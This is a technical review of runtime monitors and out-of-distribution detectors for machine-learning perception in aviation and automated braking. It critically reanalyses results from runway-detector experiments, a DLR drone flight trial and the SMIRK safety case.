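GRAM separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones equally well whether or not the network classified the familiar ones correctly. But it does no better than chance at finding the network's errors on familiar images. MSP finds many of those errors but often confuses them with unfamiliar images. GRAM had the second-best average rank of the 21 methods at out-of-distribution detection, and MSP was among the lower-ranked.

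The result for GRAM also complicates the naming scheme of Dario and colleagues, who call any method that uses the model's internal values an out-of-model-scope monitor. GRAM uses these values, yet it detects changes of distribution and not errors on familiar images. The information a monitor uses does not determine what it will detect, so engineers have to measure how well it detects both distribution changes and errors.

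Krumpl and colleagues found that out-of-distribution detection improved with model accuracy up to the standard ResNet-50's 76%, then declined slightly among more accurate networks. The particular pairing of training method and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in scores, more than either the training method or the detector alone. Engineers who retrain a model to make it more accurate therefore have to test its filter again, even if the filter is unchanged. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* similarly reports that larger models, more data and training on example outliers do not fix the weakness of detectors that rely on a classifier's features.

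### Three monitors on the runway detector

Dario and colleagues ran the experiment most relevant to aviation, because they tested a separate monitor for each class of unsuitable input. They further trained YOLOv5-n, a compact object detector, on 6,410 synthetic images taken from inside the approach cone. They then tested it on 2,212 synthetic images, each showing one runway.

The ODD monitor used rules to check the aircraft's position and attitude, but did not cover weather or light. The distribution monitor checked four image properties statistically, and the model-scope monitor checked the model's internal logits. Dario and colleagues fitted the boxes of logits only to correct detections, following the improvement by Guérin and colleagues.

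They report three measures, each a share of all n test images. With e(x) = 1 for a wrong answer and a(x) = 1 for an accepted image, as before,

safety gain = Σ e(x) · (1 − a(x)) / n

residual hazard = Σ e(x) · a(x) / n

availability cost = Σ (1 − e(x)) · (1 − a(x)) / n

Safety gain is the share of images on which the model is wrong and the filter rejects the result. Residual hazard is the share on which the model is wrong and the filter accepts the result. Availability cost is the share on which the filter rejects a correct result. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses measures with the same names to evaluate a monitor for road vehicles.

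None of the three is the error rate that the rest of the aircraft would experience, because the aircraft receives only accepted results. That rate follows from the other figures:

error rate among accepted images = residual hazard / (1 − safety gain − availability cost)

The last column of the table applies this formula to the results of Dario and colleagues.

| Monitors in use | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate among accepted images |
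|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD and distribution | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| ODD and model scope | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| Distribution and model scope | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

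The starting figure of 20.2% does not quite agree with the model's recall, given elsewhere in the paper as 0.781. With one runway per image, that recall means the model missed the runway in 21.9% of images. Dario and colleagues may have calculated the two figures at different confidence thresholds. The comparisons between monitors all start from 20.2%.

### Why the safety gain looks better than the result

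With all three monitors, the share of images that lead to an accepted error falls from 20.2% to 10.5%. The model is wrong on about 447 images, and the monitors reject 215 of these, but they also reject 688 correct answers. The model is wrong on 232 of the 1,309 images they accept (17.7%), so an accepted rectangle is only slightly more likely to be correct than one from the unmonitored model.

The three monitors together reject 40.8% of the images. Rejecting that many at random would stop 40.8% of the errors, a safety gain of 8.2%, and leave the error rate among accepted images at 20.2%. The monitors' safety gain was 9.7%, so only about 1.5 percentage points of it came from selecting images better than chance.

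The monitors differ in how well they pick out the images that the model gets wrong. The model is wrong on 38% of the images that the model-scope monitor rejects and on 18% of those it accepts, a difference far too large to be chance if the images are independent. The figures are 22% and 20% for the ODD monitor and 21% and 20% for the distribution monitor, differences that could easily be chance in a sample of this size. However, the images are not independent, because they show only 79 runways, with about 28 images of each.

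The ODD monitor can still be useful. The 15.9% of images on which it rejected a correct answer lay outside the approach cone, where the aircraft should not rely on the model whether it is right or wrong, so counting them as a loss of availability is arguably unfair. Inside the cone, the model is wrong on 19.6% of images. The other two monitors reject 19% of the in-cone images despite a correct answer and reduce the error rate among accepted images to 17.7%. The result is still poor, but the loss of availability is lower than 31.1%.

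The distribution monitor rejected 19.1% of the clean test images, more than its design would suggest. Dario and colleagues give the example of limits that exclude 1% of images for each of the four properties, which should reject at most 4% of images that resemble the training set. The test images show other runways and include views from outside the cone, so they may not follow the training distribution. The curves fitted to the four properties may also have matched the training data badly, or the experiment may have used stricter limits.

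Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because their combined safety gain of 9.7% comes close to the sum of the individual gains, 12.7%. But this result does not show that each monitor catches a special type of error. If each monitor caught its share of the errors independently of the others, the combined gain would be 10.2%. The measured gain is slightly lower, so the errors they catch overlap a little more than they would by chance.

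Without the distribution monitor, the other two monitors give an error rate of 17.6% among accepted images, almost the same as with all three, and the loss of availability falls from 31.1% to 20.3%. On clean images, the distribution monitor therefore adds rejections without making accepted results more reliable. It is meant to stop abnormal images, and Dario and colleagues tested this separately.

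### Severe noise and frosted blur

For the second test, Dario and colleagues used the altered versions of the 2,212 images, with five corruptions at three strengths each. The ODD monitor could not detect any of them, because the recorded position and attitude stayed the same. The table gives the distribution monitor's results for some of the corruptions. The last column again follows from the other results.

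| Images | Model wrong | Images rejected | Residual hazard | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 20.2% | 19.1% | 16.1% | 19.9% |
| Slight noise | 31.9% | 99.8% | 0.0% | Almost none accepted |
| Severe noise | 81.6% | 100% | 0.0% | None accepted |
| Medium defocus | 42.1% | 100% | 0.0% | None accepted |
| Slight fog | 24.2% | 40.0% | 15.3% | 25.5% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 19.4% | 32.7% | 40.6% |
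| Severe frosted blur | 40.7% | 71.7% | 12.4% | 43.8% |

Under severe noise, the monitor works as intended. The model is wrong on four out of five images, and the monitor rejects them all. Under slight noise, the model is right on 68% of images, but the monitor still rejects practically every image because it does not account for how much noise the model can tolerate.

Medium frosted blur nearly doubles the model's error rate, but the monitor rejects 19.4% of the blurred images, almost the same share as for clean ones. It accepts about 85% of the images that the model gets wrong. The model is right more often on the rejected images than on the accepted ones, so the error rate among accepted images is higher than it would be without the monitor. With the model-scope monitor added, that rate is still 41%.

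The choice of the four properties probably explains the contrast. Noise adds edges to an image and defocus removes them, so both change a property that the monitor measures. Frosted-glass filters usually move pixels short distances, which distorts the outline of the runway but may leave brightness, saturation, entropy and the total amount of edges within their limits. Engineers could add a property that responds to frosted blur, but they would first have to think of testing for it.

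The model-scope monitor hardly reacts to noise. It rejects 13% of the severely noisy images, compared with 11% of the clean ones, and stops only about 6% of the errors. This may be because noise prevents the model from drawing any rectangle for the monitor to assess. The experiment did not include an output rule to reject images without a rectangle.

In fog, the distribution monitor serves as a substitute for an ODD monitor. An ODD monitor with weather information would reject every foggy image, but the distribution monitor accepts 60% of the slightly foggy ones.

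Dario and colleagues accept a high rejection rate for corrupted images because such corruptions are relatively rare in practice. This argument does not apply to the clean images, of which the three monitors together reject 31.1% despite a correct answer. They conclude that the availability achieved so far is insufficient for safety-critical systems.

### How the threshold changes a filter

Most monitors produce a score, and engineers must choose the threshold at which the system rejects the input. AUROC does not depend on this choice, so a monitor with a good AUROC can still perform badly in use. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), Dang, Delmas and colleagues studied how to choose the threshold when engineers do not know what will go wrong in service. Three of the paper's four authors also worked on the studies by Guérin and colleagues and by Dario and colleagues, so the three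 studies are not independent evidence.

Dang and colleagues combined the three familiar data sets, two networks and four monitoring methods, which made 24 monitors. They tested each against nine threats: new classes, altered images and adversarial attacks. For every monitor and threat, they chose the threshold using four different sets of tuning images:

- familiar images only
- familiar images and examples of the threat under test
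- familiar images and examples of the other eight threats
- familiar images and examples of all nine threats

The experiments first used the threshold with the highest F1, defined as 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. In 116 of 864 runs, this produced a monitor that rejected every test image. Such a monitor can have the higher F1 when most of the tuning images produce errors. If 80% of them do, a monitor that rejects 80% of the errors and accepts 80% of the correct answers has an F1 of 0.86. Rejecting everything gives a precision of 0.8, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.89.

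Dang and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to balance the numbers of errors and correct answers before calculating F1. The other was to use the g-mean, the square root of the product of the share of errors rejected and the share of correct answers accepted. A monitor that rejects everything has a g-mean of zero. Balanced F1 tended to produce stricter monitors, while the g-mean tended to keep more correct answers.

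Thresholds worked best when the tuning images included the threat being tested. Adding other threats made the thresholds worse, even when the tested threat was also included. If engineers did not know the threat, they did best to tune on familiar images alone, using the g-mean. Dang and colleagues note that monitors exist mainly to deal with unforeseen threats, and that developers who had examples of a threat would normally use them to train the model. Many published results may therefore be too optimistic, because researchers tuned their monitors on the same type of threat they tested.

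One example shows how much the threshold matters. The monitor measures how far an image's features are from those of the training images, and the threat is an adversarial attack on CIFAR-10. The monitor's AUROC is 0.848 in every row.

| Tuning images | Measure | Errors rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar only | Balanced F1 | 97.1% | 45.1% |
| Familiar only | g-mean | 90.9% | 31.9% |
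| Familiar and the attack | Balanced F1 | 90.9% | 31.9% |
| Familiar and the attack | g-mean | 87.9% | 28.7% |
| Familiar and other threats | Balanced F1 | 93.7% | 35.1% |
| Familiar and other threats | g-mean | 61.3% | 15.7% |

The same monitor can miss 3% or 39% of the errors, depending on which set is used to tune it. Dang and colleagues picked this example because the tuning sets produced unusually different results, so the typical spread is smaller. Their experiments cover only sorting small photographs into fixed classes, and they leave object detectors such as the runway detector to future work.

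A monitor may not be worth using even with a well-chosen threshold. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluated monitors for robots by the cost of acting on their alarms. When the robot's control model was already strong, no monitor was shown to cost less than never intervening, even with thresholds chosen to minimise that cost. Some monitors reduced the cost when the control model failed more often.

### A monitor that looks for runway features inside the model

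A filter could also check whether the model has found the features it needs for its task. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* tests this idea on a vision transformer that locates the four corners of a runway. A vision transformer is a network that divides an image into patches and calculates a list of numbers for each one. The researchers trained the model on LARDv2, which succeeds LARD and contains images from a flight simulator and three sources based on satellite imagery.

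To build the monitor, they first learned 512 patterns, called atoms, such that a combination of 8 atoms closely approximates the numbers for any patch. They then compared how often each atom occurs in the four image sources. They labelled the half whose frequencies varied least between sources "contentful", because these atoms should represent things common to all runways, such as edges and threshold markings, and the rest "stylistic", because these might represent the colours or textures of one source. Finally, they trained a simple classifier to accept or reject an image based on its active atoms. Each active atom can only raise the classifier's score, so the classifier rejects an image by default if it lacks the expected atoms.

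With 34 of the 512 atoms, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.96. About 78% of the selected atoms were contentful, compared with the 50% expected from random selection. A reviewer can display the image patches that most strongly activate each of the 34 atoms, but cannot inspect the limits of a box around logits in this way.

The test was much easier than detecting the model's errors. The monitor had to accept crops that contained the runway and reject crops from the same pictures with all four runway corners outside the frame. The result shows that the monitor can tell whether a runway is in view. This would help if the earlier cropping stage chose the wrong part of the picture, but many dangerous errors occur with the runway in full view. According to the study, an error of more than two pixels can shift the calculated position by hundreds of metres. The model's median error on test images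 was 1.9 pixels and its mean was 4.4, so some errors were much larger. The experiment did not test whether the monitor rejects the images with these larger errors.

The study calls its method "out-of-model-scope" detection, but it uses the term differently from Guérin and colleagues, who count an image as outside the model scope if the model's answer is wrong. In the study, an image is outside the scope if the model's internal values lack the contentful features, so an image that has those features is in scope even if the model places a corner badly.

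The evaluation was also not fully independent, because the researchers learned the atoms from the same test images that they used to evaluate the monitor. If all four image sources share a property, such as clear skies, an atom that responds to it would count as contentful. The share of a model's weight on contentful atoms also did not predict accuracy. It was 82% for a model that started from a pretrained network and 80% for one trained from scratch, but their median errors were 1.9 and 3.2 pixels.

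### Checking the answer against the shape of the runway

Some errors are easier to find in the output than in the input. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method that satellite navigation receivers use to find faulty signals. A network estimates each runway corner's position in the image and the uncertainty of that estimate. Software finds the aircraft position and attitude that best fit the four estimated positions, calculates where the corners should then appear, and measures the disagreement with the network's estimates.

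Four corners give eight coordinates, while position and attitude have only six unknowns. The two remaining degrees of freedom make the check possible. If the network's uncertainties are correct, the sum of the squared disagreements, each divided by its variance, follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom. It exceeds 9.2 in only 1% of normal cases, so a system that tolerates 1% false alarms would reject any larger value. (The printed algorithm rejects results when the probability density is high, which would reject the normal cases. The accompanying text describes the correct rule.)

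Valentin and colleagues tested the check on only one fault, in which they changed the predictions so that the far end of the runway appeared 184 metres too close. No aircraft position fits both the correct near corners and the wrong far ones, and the altered predictions were clearly separate from the normal ones. They also held back a random fifth of the images instead of whole runways, so the network may have trained on similar pictures of the same runways.

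The check is weaker when the corner errors are correlated. If the network places all four corners 10 pixels too far to the left, they would almost perfectly match the view from an aircraft pointing in a slightly different direction, so the disagreement would stay small. A distorted windscreen could cause such an error. The image might then be in-domain and differ little from the training data, and the estimated position would be wrong even though the four corners were consistent with one another.

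## A flight trial and worked safety cases

The experiments with filters used stored images, most of them synthetic or very small. In October 2022, researchers at DLR tried a monitored detector on a real drone, which stood in for an air taxi that must not land while anyone is on the landing pad. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

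### The drone and the limits of its detector

The drone had six rotors, a downward-facing camera and a small computer that ran YOLOv7-tiny, a compact object detector, on up to 15 images per second. Torens and colleagues trained the detector on HERIDAL, a collection of aerial images for search and rescue, and on pictures from earlier test flights. They declared separate limits for the aircraft and the detector.

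| Condition | Aircraft's operational domain | Detector's ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Height above ground | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s |
| Camera angle from vertical | −45° to 45° | −10° to 10° |
| Area | Cochstedt airfield | Four overlapping zones on the airfield |

The detector's limits came from the available training data and engineering judgement. People cover fewer pixels when seen from higher up, speed blurs the image, and tilting the camera changes how a person appears in it.

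Four sub-monitors check these conditions. The altitude monitor subtracts the ground elevation on a map from the height given by satellite positioning. If the map omits buildings, the monitor overestimates the drone's height over a rooftop landing pad, because a drone 45 metres above the street might be only 15 metres above the people on the roof. The speed monitor compares the measured speed with the limit. The camera-angle monitor uses the aircraft's attitude, so it would not detect a camera mounted at a tilt unless it also had the mounting angle.

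The fourth sub-monitor checks that the drone stays inside its zones. According to Torens and colleagues, this helps to keep the images similar to the training data, because the background is fairly uniform over the airfield, but beyond it the camera would pick up trees, streets, cars and houses. Position is also much easier to check than background.

The ODD ends at 20 metres, so it doesn't cover the last part of an air taxi's descent. At 2 metres per second, those 20 metres take 10 seconds, and somebody could walk onto the pad in that time. The aircraft would need a second detector for low altitudes or a person watching the pad.

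### Setting limits from the training images

A further monitor examines the picture itself. After interviewing experts on environment perception, Torens and colleagues chose the four properties that Dario and colleagues later used for the runway detector. Each has a value from 0 to 1:

- **Brightness** is the average grey level divided by 255.
- **Saturation** is the average strength of the colours, also divided by 255.
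- **Entropy** is −Σ p(i) · log₂ p(i), where p(i) is the share of pixels with grey level i, divided by its maximum of 8 bits.
- **Edges** is the share of pixels with a value of at least 25 after an edge-detecting filter.

As with the runway detector, the limits exclude the extremes of a distribution fitted to the training images. Here it is a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1.

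Separate limits can miss unusual combinations. Torens and colleagues therefore also use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image is from the average training image and takes the correlations between properties into account. For two properties with correlation ρ, measured in standard deviations from their averages as u and v, the distance d is given by

d² = (u² − 2ρuv + v²) / (1 − ρ²).

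Suppose that entropy and edges have a correlation of 0.9. An image 1.5 standard deviations above average on both has a Mahalanobis distance of about 1.5. An image with entropy 1.5 standard deviations above average and edges 1.5 below has a distance of about 6.7. Limits of two standard deviations on each property would accept both images, but a limit of 3 on the distance would reject the second. Torens and colleagues do not publish the cut-off values they used.

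### What the twelve flights showed

All the flights used the same waypoints, with mannequins in place of people.

| Flight | Height | Speed | Camera | Planned conditions and the ODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 8 | 40 m | 5 m/s | Vertical | Inside; no mannequins on flight 1 |
| 3 | 20 m, then 30 m | 5 m/s | Vertical | Inside, partly on the lower limit |
| 7 | 40 m | 5 m/s | Vertical | Inside; ended after two minutes |
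| 12 | 40 m | 5 m/s | Vertical, tape on the lens | Inside |
| 4 | 20 m | 15 m/s | Vertical | Too fast |
| 5 | 80 m | 5 m/s | Vertical | Too high |
| 6 | 10 m | 5 m/s | Vertical | Too low |
| 9, 10 | 40 m | 5 m/s | Tilted 45° | Wrong angle |
| 11 | 15 m | 15 m/s | Vertical | Too low and too fast |

Half of the flight plans broke a limit of the ODD, so a correct monitor should have rejected most images from those flights. Torens and colleagues do not report how many images the monitor rejected. They show that the position monitor followed the drone from zone to zone, and that a timer flagged two waypoints, one that the drone reached late and one that it never came close enough to.

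A random sample of 587 of the 6,993 recorded images, labelled by hand, contained 684 mannequins. Across all the flights, the detector had a precision of 0.74 (the share of its detections that were correct) and a recall of 0.51 (the share of mannequins it found). Precision rose to 0.96 and recall to 0.87 on the images taken within the limits on altitude, speed and camera angle.

The detector's performance must differ even more between images inside and outside the ODD, because the figures for all flights include the images inside it. If half of the mannequins were in those images, the detector found only about 15% of the others. In the runway experiment, however, the model's error rate was almost the same on the images that the ODD monitor accepted as on those it rejected.

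The choice of flights probably explains much of this. Torens and colleagues flew far outside the limits, at 80 metres when the limit was 50 and with a tilt of 45° when the limit was 10°. They planned no flight between 40 and 80 metres or between 5 and 15 metres per second. The results therefore support limits on altitude and speed, but not the specific values of 50 metres and 10 metres per second, because the detector might work just as well at 60 metres or already fail at 45.

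The results inside the ODD also come from few flights. Six flights were planned within the limits, but one had no mannequins, one ended early and one had tape on the lens, which leaves three complete ordinary flights. All took place at one airfield in one week, and images from the same flight resemble each other. Showing with 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than one person in 1,000 would take about 3,000 independent encounters without a miss.

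With a recall of 0.87, the detector still missed 13% of the mannequins under the conditions it was designed for. Torens and colleagues suggest that a drone could hover over the area for a few seconds to give the detector several chances. Three images would reduce the miss rate to about 0.2% if their errors were independent, but errors in consecutive images are correlated, as with the No Entry signs.

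### Tape on the lens

For the last flight, Torens and colleagues stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a sensor fault. Height, speed and camera angle all stayed within the ODD, so the flight-limit monitors would not reject the blurred pictures. The taped lens is a physical counterpart of the defocused runway image.

The edges value was at most 0.01 in the blurred pictures and at least 0.1 in the ordinary ones, so any threshold between those values would have separated them perfectly. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly differed. Torens and colleagues found this by analysing the recorded images after the flights, and they conclude only that detecting blur in this way might be feasible. The trial used one very strong blur, so it does not show whether the check would detect a slightly dirty lens. They also compared the blurred pictures with those from the other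 flights, so the result does not show how many ordinary airfield pictures the limits from the training data would reject.

### One monitor or two

The paper's summary describes out-of-distribution detection as part of the ODD monitor, but the software diagram shows two separate monitors, one for the flight limits and one for the images. Both send their results to a switch, which treats the detector's output as trustworthy only if neither monitor reports a problem. EASA's Objective EXP-05 covers both range and distribution, so it allows either arrangement.

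The taped flight was outside the ODD if the edges value is an ODD parameter, but inside it if only the flight limits count. Torens and colleagues used the flight limits to select the images for calculating the recall of 0.87, so some of those images may be blurred, and recall with a clean lens could be higher.

When the switch rejects a result, the pilot takes over. The pilot always has the camera picture, and the design adds a warning light and a count of recent rejections. The monitors were not connected to the autopilot in the trial, so nobody tested whether a rejection would lead to a safe landing or abort. Torens and colleagues leave open whether a component may resume operating after a rejection.

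### SMIRK, a complete safety case in simulation

A safety case combines documented evidence with a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published one for the machine-learning component of SMIRK, an emergency-braking system for cars. All the evidence comes from a driving simulator, ESI Pro-SiVIC, and they insist that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

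They deliberately kept the ODD small:

- a single-lane asphalt road through open green fields, with clear markings
- a speed of at most 70 km/h and no other traffic
- at most one pedestrian, standing still or moving in a straight line at less than 15 km/h
- clear daylight with the sun overhead, and no dirt on the sensors

When SMIRK's radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a YOLOv5 network looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image. If it finds one, an autoencoder reconstructs that part of the image and rejects the object as unlike the training data if the average squared difference between the reconstruction and the original exceeds 0.004. A last check applies simple rules, for example that pedestrians must be on the ground. The car brakes at full power only if the object passes every check.

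In SMIRK, a rejection by the autoencoder stops the car from braking, whereas on the landing drone a rejection stops the automatic landing and calls in the pilot. Borg and colleagues identify two hazards. The more severe is missing a pedestrian, but the driver can still brake. The other is braking for something harmless, which can also kill and which the driver can do almost nothing about. The autoencoder reduces the risk of needless braking but increases the risk of missing a pedestrian.

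Borg and colleagues first gave the autoencoder the whole image, which looked promising for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but the background obscured the differences between pedestrians and other objects. The final version receives only the detected object, stretched to a standard shape. It can reject a traffic cone, but it no longer checks whether the car has left its ODD. They also switched the autoencoder off for objects closer than 10 metres, because it was unreliable at that range.

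### Results with and without the detector

The simulator had eight pedestrian figures and used five simple shapes, such as cubes and cones, as out-of-distribution objects. Borg and colleagues used different figures for development and for the final verification, and a separate company led the verification. The results cover 208,884 images.

| Measure | Limit | Without autoencoder | With autoencoder |
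|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a correct detection, up to 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Images with a missed pedestrian, up to 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, up to 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, up to 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK with the autoencoder meets every requirement. For the last row, this is true only under the limit used in the verification, which allowed 3% of sequences to fail. The written requirement allows only 1% to fail, because it says that the component may miss the pedestrian at most once in five images in 99% of sequences. Under the written requirement, SMIRK fails with the autoencoder because of repeated misses, and it fails without the autoencoder because of false detections.

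The published counts show that, within 80 metres, the autoencoder rejected 307 false detections, nearly all of them simple shapes, and 2,762 correct detections of pedestrians. Only one rejection in ten was right, and all the pedestrians it wrongly rejected were within 50 metres of the car.

They were also mostly the same person. The verification set contained three figures, and the autoencoder's effect on them differed greatly.

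| Figure | Correct detections before | Lost to the autoencoder | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 67,495 | 13 | 0.02% |
| Child | 63,408 | 203 | 0.3% |
| Male construction worker | 67,555 | 2,546 | 3.8% |

The development images showed two men and a woman in casual or business clothes. The autoencoder tended to reject the construction worker because he was unlike them, even though road workers are within SMIRK's ODD and the YOLOv5 network had recognised him.

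One design rule makes such a mistake worse. Borg and colleagues made the autoencoder's rejection of an object permanent because each scenario contains only one object. If the autoencoder rejects the first image of the worker, the car will not brake for him, even if the next image, a tenth of a second later, looks normal.

Tests of the whole system did not expose this problem. In 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity every time and avoided 23 collisions. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. In 13 further scenarios, SMIRK never braked for a shape. A second run with slightly varied numbers also succeeded. Only four of the scenarios involved the construction worker, or eight counting the varied versions. If SMIRK failed to brake for him in 3.8% of encounters, all eight tests would still succeed about 74% of the time.

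### The argument built on these results

Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe. It has six stages: scope, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. Each stage produces an argument and supporting documents, 34 in total. The main claim is that the component meets its share of the system's safety requirements within the ODD.

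For SMIRK, that system requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Borg and colleagues split it into two requirements for the component, which has to identify pedestrians (the "if" part) and reject false detections that do not resemble the training data (the "only if" part).

The second step is the weak point, because resembling the training data is not the same as being a pedestrian. The construction worker is a pedestrian but does not resemble the data closely enough. A shop-window dummy beside the road probably would, and so would pass. The argument works for cubes and cones because they look nothing like people. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator limits the variety of such counterexamples, since a scene contains only what someone has put there. On a real road, the autoencoder would also receive images of animals, bins and plastic bags.

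The numerical limits are a second weakness. Borg and colleagues adapted several of them from earlier work on pedestrian detection and checked that they were workable for SMIRK, whereas Pai's limit for missed signs starts from a permitted failure rate per flight hour. SMIRK's results can show that a component meets the 7% limit on missed pedestrians, but not what the resulting accident rate would be.

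### Where out-of-distribution detection belongs in a safety argument

In SMIRK, out-of-distribution detection mainly supports the claim about false braking. Hodge and colleagues give this detection a role in several steps of a system's development and use. Paterson co-wrote both their review and AMLAS, so the two are not fully independent.

The first step is to specify the system. At this step, Hodge and colleagues want a measurable requirement for the detector, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate, instead of a call for "a robust OOD detector". Under SMIRK's requirements, the component must identify pedestrians whatever their appearance, but there is no numerical target for this. If the requirements had allowed the autoencoder to reject at most 1% of correct detections for any type of pedestrian, it would have failed on the construction worker.

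In data management, engineers can use out-of-distribution techniques to look for gaps in the data, irrelevant images and wrong labels. Hodge and colleagues also suggest using them to keep the data sets consistent. SMIRK shows a risk in enforcing that consistency. If the engineers had made the verification images resemble the development images, they might have removed the construction worker, and the test would not have revealed how the autoencoder handles him.

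After deployment, the detector helps show whether the safety case's assumptions still hold. Hodge and colleagues call for a plan that states what the system does immediately after an alert, how engineers assess the alert's importance and how they correct its cause. An alert can mean that the safety case needs revision. For example, if SMIRK were used on real roads and kept rejecting people in high-visibility jackets, its developers would have to collect new images, retrain both networks and repeat the verification.

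Hodge and colleagues also identify gaps in the research. They write that nobody had systematically examined how engineers plan and apply out-of-distribution detection as part of safety engineering. Many detectors cannot distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones that the model gets wrong, and they become less reliable when the training labels contain errors. Most of the data-checking techniques that Hodge and colleagues discuss also ignore the order in which inputs arrive. For a braking system that receives ten images per second, one rejected image is very different from ten in a row, but a detector that judges each image separately cannot tell the difference.
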